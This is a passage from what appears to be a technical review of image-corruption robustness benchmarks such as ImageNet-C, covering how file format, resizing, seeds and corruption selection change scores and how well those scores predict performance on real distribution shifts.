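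A tester can check this by leaving out each family in turn, or by drawing random sets of families and recomputing the score. For ResNet-50's relative mCE, the second method would give a standard error of about 5, which is as large as the difference from AlexNet. This is a rough figure because Hendrycks and Dietterich picked the types by hand and several of them overlap. It also leaves out types that nobody has programmed, and the ranking may differ on those. When two models are close, it is most useful to add the weight at which their order changes, such as 55.6% for fog with A and B, because a reader who knows the local weather can judge whether fog should count for more or less than that.

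## File formats, code and settings that change the score

Two testers can both report a network's accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise at level 5 but use different images, for example if one downloads the finished files and the other runs the corruption code on the original photographs. The resulting difference in accuracy can be large enough to change which training method looks better.

### Compressed files and pictures altered in memory

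Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so each image has some compression damage on top of its intended corruption. A tester can avoid this by corrupting each image in memory and passing it straight to the network.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared the two methods on InceptionV3, an image network. They trained one copy normally and another on photographs with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation at most 0.4. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severity levels.

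| Corruption | Ordinary, in memory | Ordinary, files | Noise-trained, in memory | Noise-trained, files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 36.6 | 67.5 | 40.3 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 34.3 | 67.5 | 38.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 34.7 | 66.4 | 37.7 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 31.1 | 43.4 | 32.9 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 | 19.3 | 39.4 | 29.8 |
| Zoom blur | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.0 | 33.1 |
| Fog | 59.9 | 52.4 | 54.0 | 52.3 |
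| Contrast | 45.2 | 35.9 | 39.0 | 35.8 |

The files were harder in every case but one. The ordinary network lost 1.5 to 9.3 points, and the noise-trained network lost 27 to 29 points on the three noises. On level 5 Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 57% to 10%, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

The files therefore hide most of the benefit of noise training, as well as the accuracy it loses on fog and contrast. Noise training lowered accuracy on both by about 6 points in memory, but by no more than 0.2 points on the files. At the mildest fog level, the noise-trained network trailed the ordinary one by 2.1 points in memory and led it by 1.6 points on the files.

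The ordinary network's overall averages, 45.0% in memory and 38.8% on the files, are not directly comparable. The in-memory average leaves out Gaussian noise. It also leaves out motion blur, snow and frost, because Ford and colleagues had trouble installing software that the corruption code needs.

### Why compression changes noise

JPEG software separates a picture into brightness and colour, and usually stores the colour at half the resolution. It then cuts the picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of patterns, from smooth to finely detailed. To save space, it rounds the amount of each pattern, most coarsely for the fine ones.

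Rounding fine patterns coarsely does little harm to photographs because most of their content is in the smooth patterns. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over smooth and fine patterns (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*), so coarse rounding changes it more. Halving the colour resolution also averages the colour noise over squares of 2×2 pixels, which halves its standard deviation. The network had trained on noise that was independent at every pixel, so the compressed noise was probably unlike its training noise, even though its strength was within the training range.

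JPEG compression can also erase faint patterns in low-contrast images. At level 5, the contrast corruption shrinks a pattern of size 100 to 5. If the rounding step is 12, JPEG rounds 5 to 0 and the pattern disappears, while the image in memory keeps a faint version of it. At level 4, the ordinary network's accuracy was 30.7% on images in memory and 16.2% on the JPEG files.

Ford and colleagues attribute the gap to compression, but image size may also contribute. InceptionV3 normally takes images 299 pixels wide, while the released images are 224 pixels wide. The ordinary network lost about 6 points even at the mildest levels of fog and contrast, which seems a lot for light compression alone.

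### How many models change places

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models. Because of Ford's result, they scored in-memory and on-disk corruptions separately, and they confirmed that compression can change accuracy significantly. For ImageNetV2, a newer set of unaltered test photographs, they used by default a version saved with JPEG settings close to ImageNet's.

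Their two sets of corruptions differed in more than compression. They wrote their own code for the in-memory versions. Each set has 19 types, but glass blur is only on disk and greyscale is only in memory. If a network scored 20% on glass blur and 65% on greyscale, this swap alone would raise the in-memory average by (65 − 20)/19, or 2.4 points.

*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) uses the same testbed and reports both averages for 16 models, most of them tested on a tenth of the images. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the models.

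| Model | In memory | Files | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2 | 83.9 | 76.1 | 7.9 |
| ViT-L-16-384 | 75.3 | 65.7 | 9.5 |
| FixResNeXt-101 | 72.6 | 59.6 | 13.0 |
| ResNet-152 (SimCLR) | 63.8 | 57.4 | 6.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L-14 | 61.0 | 58.1 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 42.4 | 39.6 | 2.8 |

Across all 16 models, the gap ranged from almost nothing to 13 points. Only three of the 120 pairs of models changed order, one of them CLIP ViT-L-14 and the SimCLR network. The distances between models changed more than their order did. For example, FixResNeXt-101 led CLIP by 11.7 points in memory but by 1.5 on the files.

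The three largest gaps are for models designed for images wider than 224 pixels, which again suggests that image size matters as well as compression. The different lists of corruption types could explain much of the 2- to 3-point gaps.

Rankings can change more when some of the models were trained with noise. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) scored their networks on the released files and on 12 corruption types without the extra compression. Patch Gaussian adds noise to a random square of each training picture, and DropBlock blanks out regions of the network's internal signals during training. The table gives the mean corruption error (lower is better).

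| Network | Released files (AlexNet = 100) | No extra compression (ordinary ResNet-50 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 75.3 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, Gaussian noise | 73.9 | 89.8 |
| ResNet-50, DropBlock | 73.4 | 97.1 |
| ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian | 71.4 | 87.2 |
| ResNet-200, ordinary | 67.5 | 88.1 |

DropBlock scores slightly better than Gaussian noise training on the files but far worse without the extra compression. ResNet-200 beats the Patch Gaussian network by 3.9 points on the files but trails it by 0.9 without the compression. The columns also differ in reference network and number of corruption types, so compression may not explain everything. But when Lopes and colleagues left out the noise types, Gaussian noise training lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's score by only about 1% in both versions. The difference between the versions therefore comes mainly from the noise types,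 as it did for Ford and colleagues.

### Resizing, interpolation and cropping

Photographs come in many sizes, so a tester has to resize them before or after adding the corruption, and the order matters, as it does for noise and blur. Suppose the tester adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 to a picture 448 pixels wide, then halves its width by averaging each square of 2×2 pixels. The standard deviation drops to 0.09, which lowers the noise from level 3 of ImageNet-C to about level 1.

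The interpolation method, which determines how the software calculates the new pixels, also affects the result. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies one existing pixel instead of averaging several, so the noise in this example would stay at 0.18 even if the tester resized last. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) used nearest-neighbour interpolation because it was the default in the Python image library PIL. Current versions of Pillow, PIL's successor, default to bicubic interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels. The same line of code can therefore produce different images on computers with different library versions. The 2021 study also treated resizing as a corruption, which lets a tester separate the effect of size from the effects of other corruptions.

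The order of compression and resizing matters as well. In *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning*, Ehrlich, Davis and colleagues (2020) compressed their pictures before resizing or cropping them, and warn that the reverse order would lose an unrealistic amount of quality. An 8-pixel block covers 1.6% of the width of a 500-pixel photograph but 3.6% of a 224-pixel one, so rounding destroys larger parts of the object. They also note that the JPEG quality number is not part of the JPEG standard and is not stored in the file. A tester who reports "quality 18" therefore has to name the software too.

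Preprocessing can crop out part of a test image without anyone noticing. *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023) describes a common procedure for ImageNet photographs, which resizes them to 256×256 pixels and keeps the central 224×224. The released ImageNet-C files are already 224×224, so the same steps would enlarge them to 256×256 and then cut off about 23% of the picture.

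### Different tests under the same name

Papers differ in which alterations they include in "ImageNet-C". The usual set has 75, made up of 15 types at five severity levels. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) averages over 95, because it includes the four development types. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) also uses all 19 types, on smaller pictures, and *SwordBench* starts from the same 19. The four extra types are easier on average. The AlexNet error rates listed in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) average 78.9% over the usual 15 types and 78.1% over all 19.

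Two lists of 15 corruptions can differ. Ford and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, include speckle noise and Gaussian blur but not Gaussian noise or frost. Their CIFAR-10-C table also numbers the severity levels from 0 to 4, while their ImageNet-C table numbers them from 1 to 5. As a result, the 55.3% accuracy their text gives for contrast at level 5 is in the level 4 row of the CIFAR-10-C table.

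CIFAR-10-C is stored as uncompressed arrays instead of JPEG files. On its shot noise, a noise-trained network beat an ordinary one by 32.5 points. On ImageNet shot noise, the corresponding gap was 4.5 points with the ImageNet-C files and 28.8 points when the noise was added in memory. The networks and images differ between the two datasets, but storage format probably explains much of why noise training looks so much better on CIFAR-10-C than on the ImageNet-C files.

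Papers calculate mean corruption error on CIFAR-10-C differently. Lopes and colleagues divide by the errors of their own ordinary network, Fischer and Alemi divide by those of a network from Yin and colleagues, and *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* does not divide by a reference network's errors. For ImageNet-C, Fischer and Alemi warn that researchers use slightly different pipelines, and say they took both the AlexNet errors and the version of the data from Yin and colleagues.

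A reference error measured on one version of the images does not suit errors measured on another. In Feuer and colleagues' results, AlexNet's error is 79.8% on images saved to files and 76.9% on images generated in memory. Dividing errors measured on the saved files by the in-memory reference would raise a mean corruption error of 76.7 to about 79.6 for the same network.

### Random seeds and repeated tests

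A random seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. It affects the network's training and, when the tester generates the corrupted pictures in memory, also the corruption. New random noise hardly changes the measured accuracy on 50,000 pictures but could shift it by about 1.6 percentage points on 1,000.

Retraining with a different random seed can change the score more. *Suppress and Diversify* used its method to train a ResNet-18 with eight different seeds, and accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%. That is 1.3 to 4.7 points above the baseline's 32.9%, but the comparison includes only one baseline result, which could also have been higher or lower with another seed.

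Published results for the same network design show roughly how much scores vary between papers. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on the released files, Lopes et al. report a mean corruption error of 75.3 and Hendrycks and Dietterich report 76.7. Ford et al. and Yin et al. both tested an ordinary Wide ResNet-28-10 on fog in CIFAR-10-C. Their average accuracies differ by 0.4 points, but at the strongest level one network scored 76.6% and the other 74.3%.

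Some recent benchmarks also measure how the choice of score changes a ranking. *CrowdCC* (2026) tested 26 networks that count people in photographs and ranked types of corruption by the damage they did. It measured damage by both the mean absolute error, the average miscount, and the root mean squared error, which gives large miscounts more weight. Camera motion blur ranked five places lower under the second measure than under the first, and viewpoint shift ranked four places higher. *CrowdCC* still describes the ranking as robust to the choice of measure, which may be fair for the overall pattern but not for those two types.

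*RobustSpring* (2025) found that the ranking of models for optical flow, the task of estimating how each pixel moves between two frames, depends on whether the tester combines the results using the average, the median or the Schulze method, which ranks models by comparing them in pairs on each corruption. It also found that ignoring every pixel covered by rain, about 90% of the picture, changed the robustness score by at most 5%.

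### What a report must state

Another tester can repeat a corruption test only if the report includes the following details.

| Detail | What to state | Difference it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Name and version of the corruption code and image libraries | A library's default interpolation changed from nearest-neighbour to bicubic |
| Parameters | Every type, level and setting, and the software behind any JPEG quality number | "ImageNet-C" can mean 15 or 19 types, and "level 4" can be the strongest level |
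| Order of operations | Image size, resizing, cropping and compression, in sequence | Noise of 0.18 becomes 0.09 if the picture is halved afterwards |
| Storage | Altered in memory, or saved, and in which format | One network scored 57% in memory and 10% on the files |
| Seeds | Seeds for training and for the corruptions, and the number of runs | Eight training runs scored from 34.2% to 37.6% |
| Reference figures | The reference network's error on each type, and the pictures used to measure it | The same ResNet-50 scores 75.3 or 100 |

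A report can still omit a setting that the tester didn't know about, such as a library default. To catch this, the tester can publish a few uncompressed altered pictures, along with a freely available network's score on each corruption type. Anyone repeating the test can then run that network first. If Ford and colleagues' ordinary InceptionV3 scores 36.6% on Gaussian noise but the report gives 40.3%, they have probably used the compressed files.

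## What a score says about changes that were not tested

Even a score that any laboratory can reproduce covers only the perturbation families on the test's list. People who quote the score usually mean it to cover other changes too, and their reasoning has this form:

1. The model does well on the listed families.
2. The listed families represent the others that the model will meet.
3. So the model will do well on the others.

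The test supports the first statement. The third follows only if the second is true, and running the test gives no evidence about that.

The claim that a score also applies to untested changes can mean two things. It can mean that the ranking holds, so the model with the better score on the listed changes will also do better on others. Or it can mean that the accuracy holds, so a model with 70% accuracy on the listed changes will have about 70% on others. The ranking is enough for choosing between two networks, but an engineer deciding whether a car may drive itself needs to know the accuracy. Most of the research concerns the ranking.

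### How closely training resembles the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that training can resemble the test even when it excludes those corruptions. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one kind of augmentation (random changes to the training images), and tested them all on motion blur, which none had trained on. Networks trained with geometric changes, such as shifts, did much better than an ordinary network, while those trained with colour changes did no better. The training method overlays several altered copies of each picture, and overlaying shifted copies makes the picture look blurred.

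To study this effect, Mintun and colleagues needed a distance between two kinds of alteration. They took an ordinary image network and read off $\hat f(x)$, the numbers in its last layer before the answer. They described an alteration $t$ by how far it moves these numbers, averaged over a sample of images:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Two alterations are similar if their values of $f$ are close, even if their code has nothing in common.

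A training scheme produces a whole range of alterations, and so does a corruption type. Comparing the two averages turned out to be misleading. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the distance between the mixture's average and impulse noise grew steadily as the share of impulse noise fell. But the error on impulse noise stayed low until that share was almost zero, because networks can learn from rare examples. They therefore defined the minimal sample distance, which uses only the closest alteration in a large sample $\mathbb{A}$ from the training scheme $p_a$:

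$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

Here $p_c$ is the corruption type, with all its random variations. Suppose $f$ outputs only two numbers, and the corruption's average is at (10, 0). A training scheme puts 99% of its alterations at (0, 8) and 1% at (9, 0). The averages are 12.7 apart, but the minimal sample distance is 1, which fits the low error a network trained this way would probably have on this corruption.

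To check whether the distance predicts errors, they trained a network with each of the $2^9=512$ subsets of nine ordinary image changes, five geometric and four of colour, and measured its error on the 15 corruption types of CIFAR-10-C. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 types and highest for impulse noise (0.90). It was much lower for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). The networks differed only in their augmentations, so this is good evidence that training on similar changes lowers the error on most corruption types, at least for small photographs and one network design.

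Published training methods show the same pattern. Patch Gaussian, which adds squares of noise to training images, resembles the noise types and also glass blur, which swaps neighbouring pixels and so behaves more like noise than like blur. A rule that bars Gaussian noise from training but allows a similar noise therefore does little to protect the test.

### Ten corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C

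If a method does well partly because its training resembles ImageNet-C, it should do worse on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built such a set as follows:

1. They wrote 30 new corruptions at ten strengths each, adapting image filters and noise patterns from the internet and keeping the pictures readable.
2. They put together 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions. In each set, the average error of an ordinarily trained network had to be within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
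3. For each candidate set, they measured the distance from every new corruption to its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-C and averaged these distances.
4. They kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance.

Matching the difficulty matters because stronger corruptions probably move a picture further in the feature space, so an unmatched search would tend to pick the harshest ones. Mintun and colleagues also fixed the procedure before they looked at any training method's results, so they could not choose corruptions that made a particular method look bad.

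The table gives ImageNet error in percent. The last column shows how much of each method's ImageNet-C lead over ordinary training remained on the new set. AutoAugment trains on combinations of ordinary image changes that an automatic search selected.

| Training | ImageNet-C | Ten dissimilar types | Change | Lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | +0.7 | 65% |
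| Altered textures | 52.4 | 55.8 | +3.4 | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | +3.2 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | +7.3 | 13% |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | +5.1 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | +4.4 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | +7.3 | 55% |

Every augmentation method had a higher error on the new set. AugMix and Patch Gaussian had the same error on ImageNet-C, but AugMix's was 4.2 points lower on the new set. Patch Gaussian also did worse than AutoAugment there, after beating it by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10, error rose by 1.6 to 6.8 points for three methods, but by only 0.1 for the ordinary network.

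The new set is not harder in general. Mintun and colleagues tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from their design or from extra training data. The networks' errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points, and three of the five did better on the new set. The comparison is less controlled for ANT and the two DeepAugment networks, because Mintun and colleagues used versions that other researchers had trained with different settings.

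The average over the ten types also hides large differences. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error on single-frequency noise by 31 points but on inverse sparkles by only about 2. Every method improved on blue noise, by 8 to 34 points. Mintun and colleagues say that blue noise conceptually resembles impulse noise and that its large distance may be a failure of their measure. If it doesn't belong in the set, the true losses are larger. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian gave almost no benefit, with errors of 57.3% and 57.2% compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. AugMix still had a clearly lower error, at 54.3%.

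Another experiment suggests why broad training schemes kept more of their lead than narrow ones. Training on a fixed set of about 1,000 random AugMix alterations matched full AugMix training on CIFAR-10-C. Training on the alterations closest to the test corruptions improved accuracy by only about 1 point, while training on the furthest ones lowered it by about 5. A few similar examples are therefore enough, and adding dissimilar ones does little harm. A developer who doesn't know which corruptions a system will meet should train on a wide variety of changes, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that one of them resembles the unknown corruption.

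### Holding back some types of corruption

Mintun and colleagues compare corruption tests to ordinary machine learning, with augmentations as the training examples and corruption types as the test examples. Both sets are tiny by machine learning standards, since ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types and several training methods combine only about ten basic changes. Researchers normally use one set of examples for development choices and keep another for the final test. Mintun and colleagues argue that corruption types need the same division.

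The final types have to be unlike the development types, not just named differently. ImageNet-C has four development types, but Mintun and colleagues expect them to work badly for this purpose because they are too similar to the other 15. Speckle noise, for example, resembles the Gaussian noise among the 15. If a developer tunes a method on speckle noise and then tests it on Gaussian noise, the result is weak evidence of how well the method copes with a branch in front of the camera.

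Some researchers now test on both the original corruptions and the dissimilar ones. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) did so in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, for networks trained on generated and repainted pictures. One method they compared against trains on patches of noise, and they removed from it every noise type that appears in either test set. This is stricter than the usual practice, though evidence from Mintun and colleagues suggests that other noises could still resemble those in the tests. The dissimilar set is also public, so once developers routinely compare their methods on it, they will start choosing methods that suit it, and it will no longer be held out.

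### When the training data already contain the test

Researchers who train a network on ImageNet can control which alterations it sees, but they can't do this with billions of pictures from the internet. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a large collection of web pictures, and easily found photographs with noise, blur, bad weather and compression damage like those in ImageNet-C. They argue that a network trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-C because it has already seen similar damage. In that case, its score is much weaker evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar damage.

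As an alternative, they designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the internet. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small photographs with matching colours. Others cover it with stickers or geometric shapes, or change the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. They tested 58 vision models on more than 130,000 altered pictures, sorted into 16 broad classes. Scores levelled off on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, but varied widely between models on the new distortions. For nine models trained on web pictures, the standard deviation of the scores was about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other benchmarks of unfamiliar images.

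Li and colleagues also used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features a network computes for two sets of images. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for the new distortions.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that the distortions are unfamiliar. Li and colleagues adjusted the strengths so that, at the highest level, either people or a particular vision model would do no better than guessing. Some of the low scores therefore come from strong distortion, which probably increases the feature distance too. Mintun and colleagues matched the difficulty of their two sets to avoid this problem. The search through LAION doesn't depend on strength, and it is still good evidence that ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer new to networks trained on web pictures.

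Whether familiarity matters depends on what the tester wants to conclude. If a car will drive in fog and its network has trained on many foggy pictures, a good score on fog is what the engineer wants. The familiarity is a problem only when the engineer uses that score to predict how the network will handle changes it has not seen. LAION-C tests unfamiliar changes more directly, but its images are less realistic, since no camera on a road will produce a mosaic of small photographs. The best models matched or beat the best of the 19 people in the study, which shows that these models can handle some very odd pictures but doesn't show how they handle a wet lens at night.

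### Real photographs as a check

Natural shifts are another test of the second statement, because nobody programmed them. If robustness to artificial corruptions carries over to changes in general, networks that do well on ImageNet-C should also do well on real photographs from new sources.

When Taori and colleagues tested this with their 204 ImageNet models, they first had to separate robustness from general skill. The relative mCE does this by subtracting each network's clean error. Taori and colleagues instead fitted a curve $\beta$ to the results of 78 ordinary networks, which gives the accuracy on the new photographs that one would expect from the accuracy on the standard ones. A network's effective robustness is what it achieves beyond that:

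$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy on the standard test set and $\text{acc}_2$ the accuracy on the shifted one.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" calculated effective robustness on image corruptions and on ImageNetV2. Across the networks with special training or extra data, the correlation between the two was only 0.24. The correlation between effective robustness to adversarial attacks and on ImageNetV2 was −0.05. Most training methods designed for robustness gave no benefit on real photographs beyond what the networks' standard accuracy predicted. The main exception was training on much more data, which helped only a little, at best reducing the accuracy drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

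Some results were more favourable. DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet objects. Individual corruptions also differed in how well they predicted real results. Brightness and Gaussian blur were among the better predictors, but training on either one didn't make networks much more robust to photographs from new sources.

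### Six categories of corruption

An average over ImageNet-C might predict real results badly because of the types of corruption it contains. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested this with 40 corruptions. They calculated the overlap score for every pair, which gave each corruption a list of 40 scores, and grouped corruptions with similar lists into six categories. Five correspond roughly to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour distortion, and the sixth contains the corruptions that fit nowhere else.

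They then measured how many points of accuracy 21 networks lost under each corruption. The average correlation between the networks' accuracy losses was 0.67 for two corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for two in different categories. How well a network tolerates blur is therefore a poor predictor of how much accuracy it will lose when the colours change. This is the most direct evidence against treating a score on a few similar families as a measure of general robustness.

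To find out which lists of corruptions predict results on natural images, Laugros and colleagues drew thousands of random benchmarks from the 40 corruptions. For each benchmark, they correlated the 21 networks' average losses with their losses on five image sets: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. The table gives the average correlation over these five sets.

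| Categories | Corruptions per category | Size of the list | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

Among lists with the same number of corruptions, those that covered more categories predicted better. Larger lists also predicted better when the number of categories stayed at six. Laugros and colleagues then varied how evenly lists of 12 corruptions were spread over six categories. The average correlation fell from 0.740 for lists that drew equally from each category to 0.680 for the most uneven lists. ImageNet-C, with 15 corruptions, reached 0.702, below the average for lists with only one corruption from each category.

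These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. With 21 independent networks, a correlation of 0.70 would have a 95% interval from about 0.38 to 0.87. The comparison between lists is more precise than this interval suggests because each list was scored on the same networks, but the order could still change with other networks. ImageNetV2 also goes against the trend, since ImageNet-C predicted it with a correlation of 0.857, compared with 0.785 for the best type of list in the table. Laugros and colleagues don't know why.

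### Street scenes in real bad weather

Artificial and real damage match more closely in images from cameras on cars. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied segmentation networks, which label every pixel. The networks had been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes taken in ordinary weather. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes photographs with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity level 3, and on ACDC, a set of real street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow.

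The score was the mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted areas match the true ones. Across the networks, the correlation between the average score under the 15 corruptions and the score on ACDC was 0.759. It was slightly higher when Agnihotri and colleagues used each network's worst corruption instead of the average. Individual pairs of artificial and real conditions varied much more:

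| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The brightness corruption in ImageNet-C predicts results at night badly, as expected, because it makes pictures lighter. The benchmark's artificial fog also matches real fog poorly, perhaps because ImageNet-C draws fog without regard to distance. Frost, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the photograph, predicted results in fog better than artificial fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues tested only about 26 networks on street scenes, so the 95% interval for fog is wide, from roughly −0.04 to 0.65, and overlaps the one for frost. Still, a perturbation's name is a poor guide to the real condition it represents.

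The evidence is too weak for Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that artificial corruptions can reliably replace photographs taken in bad weather. A correlation of 0.759 leaves more than 40% of the variation between networks unexplained, and the study uses only one severity level. It also doesn't separate robustness from general skill, so a network that segments clear streets well may do better on both tests for that reason alone. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), which tested 76 segmentation networks, found a strong correlation between clean scores and scores under the worst corruption. If clean Cityscapes scores predicted ACDC results as well as the corruption scores do, the corruption test would add nothing to the comparison.

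### Why the studies disagree

The results look contradictory, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.86, but the studies measured different things:

| Study | Real images | What it correlated | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | ImageNetV2 | Accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts | 0.24 |
| Laugros and colleagues | ImageNetV2 | Points of accuracy lost | 0.86 |
| Laugros and colleagues | Average of five sets | Points of accuracy lost | 0.70 |
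| Agnihotri and colleagues | Street scenes in bad weather | The scores themselves | 0.76 |

The first two rows use the same real photographs, so the photographs cannot explain the gap. The difference in how the studies measure robustness probably explains much of it. Among ordinary networks, clean accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, so the points lost on ImageNetV2 also depend mostly on clean accuracy. Losses under corruption tend to depend on clean accuracy too, which would make the two losses correlated. Taori and colleagues remove the effect of clean accuracy, and little correlation remains. Laugros and colleagues say that the clean accuracies they compare are similar, but this is doubtful because their networks range from the small ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101 trained on extra data.

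An invented example shows how both findings can hold at once (accuracy in percent):

| Network | Clean | Artificial corruptions | Real bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 60 | 30 | 48 |
| K | 70 | 42 | 59 |
| L | 80 | 54 | 70 |
| K after noise training | 70 | 52 | 59 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.89, so the network with the higher corruption score is usually the better one. But noise training raised K's corruption score by 10 points without helping in real weather. The test is useful for comparing networks that differ in general quality, but misleading for deciding whether noise training was worthwhile.

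Similarity between the artificial and the real changes also matters. ACDC photographs show places like those in Cityscapes and differ mainly in weather and light, which ImageNet-C is meant to imitate. ObjectNet varies backgrounds and viewpoints, which no blur or noise reproduces. Mintun and colleagues suggest the same explanation for an earlier conflict. Hendrycks and other researchers had found that training with artificial changes helped on some real images, while Taori and colleagues mostly found no benefit. The two groups used different real and artificial images, so the similarity may have differed. Mintun and colleagues didn't measure it for those image sets, so this remains a hypothesis.

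The differences also come partly from the choice of task and networks. A segmentation network has to outline small objects, and the street-scene study used networks trained on the same data without special protection against corruption. Many networks in the other two studies were trained specifically for robustness, and results on artificial and real changes are most likely to differ for such networks.

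*STAMP* (2026) estimates models' performance on unfamiliar data without using that data. Across the ImageNet-C corruption types, the rank correlation between its estimates and the accuracy of 27 models ranged from 0.756 for contrast to 0.929 for brightness. If one estimate per model predicts the order of models on all 15 types, that order must be fairly similar across them. This doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.10 that Laugros and colleagues found between categories, because *STAMP* predicts accuracy itself, while they compared losses.

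*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compared ways of training vision transformers, a common type of image network, and found that they ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts. On ImageNet-C, a network that was pretrained and then fine-tuned scored 75.5%, one trained from scratch scored 72.2%, and three trained to imitate another network's internal attention patterns each scored about 71%. The paper attributes the change in ranking partly to how corruption types interact with the training augmentations. But the first two scores come from one training run each, and one of the imitating networks gained 6.1 points by completing its training schedule, which is more than the gap between the methods.

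### The order can carry over when the level does not

All these correlations compare networks with one another, so a correlation can be 1 even if every network fails on a new family. If three networks score 70%, 60% and 50% on the listed families and 7%, 6% and 5% on a new one, the first set of scores predicts the order of the second perfectly.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* ran 61 object detectors on the usual 15 corruptions and on eight of the depth-based corruptions by Kar and colleagues, all at severity level 3. Detectors' scores on the two groups were strongly correlated. Most corruptions lowered the scores significantly but left them at reasonable values, while depth-based fog and two kinds of depth-based motion blur made the detectors fail almost completely. An engineer who relied on the usual 15 would have chosen a fairly good detector but greatly overestimated its performance in depth-based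 fog. Some of the images in these three conditions may also have been unreadable for people.

### Families nobody has thought of

A good score on a finite list of perturbation families cannot rule out failure on a family outside the list. Suppose a network $f$ does well on every listed family, and some other family leaves a trace that a program can detect, such as a particular pattern of glare. Then we can build a network $g$ that answers wrongly whenever it detects the trace and otherwise gives the same answers as $f$. If the trace never appears in inputs from the listed families, $f$ and $g$ get the same score, and more testing on those families will not distinguish them.

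*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) constructed a similar case with generated pictures. A classifier trained on correctly labelled generated pictures and deliberately mislabelled real ones did badly on real pictures, but someone choosing between models only by their results on generated pictures could not have noticed. The paper also reports that, for models trained without deliberate mislabelling, errors on generated pictures give some indication of errors on real ones. Ordinary networks are not built to defeat a test, so good performance on a varied list of perturbations is some evidence about perturbation families not on the list. How much evidence depends on how networks usually behave, which cannot be learned from the list itself.

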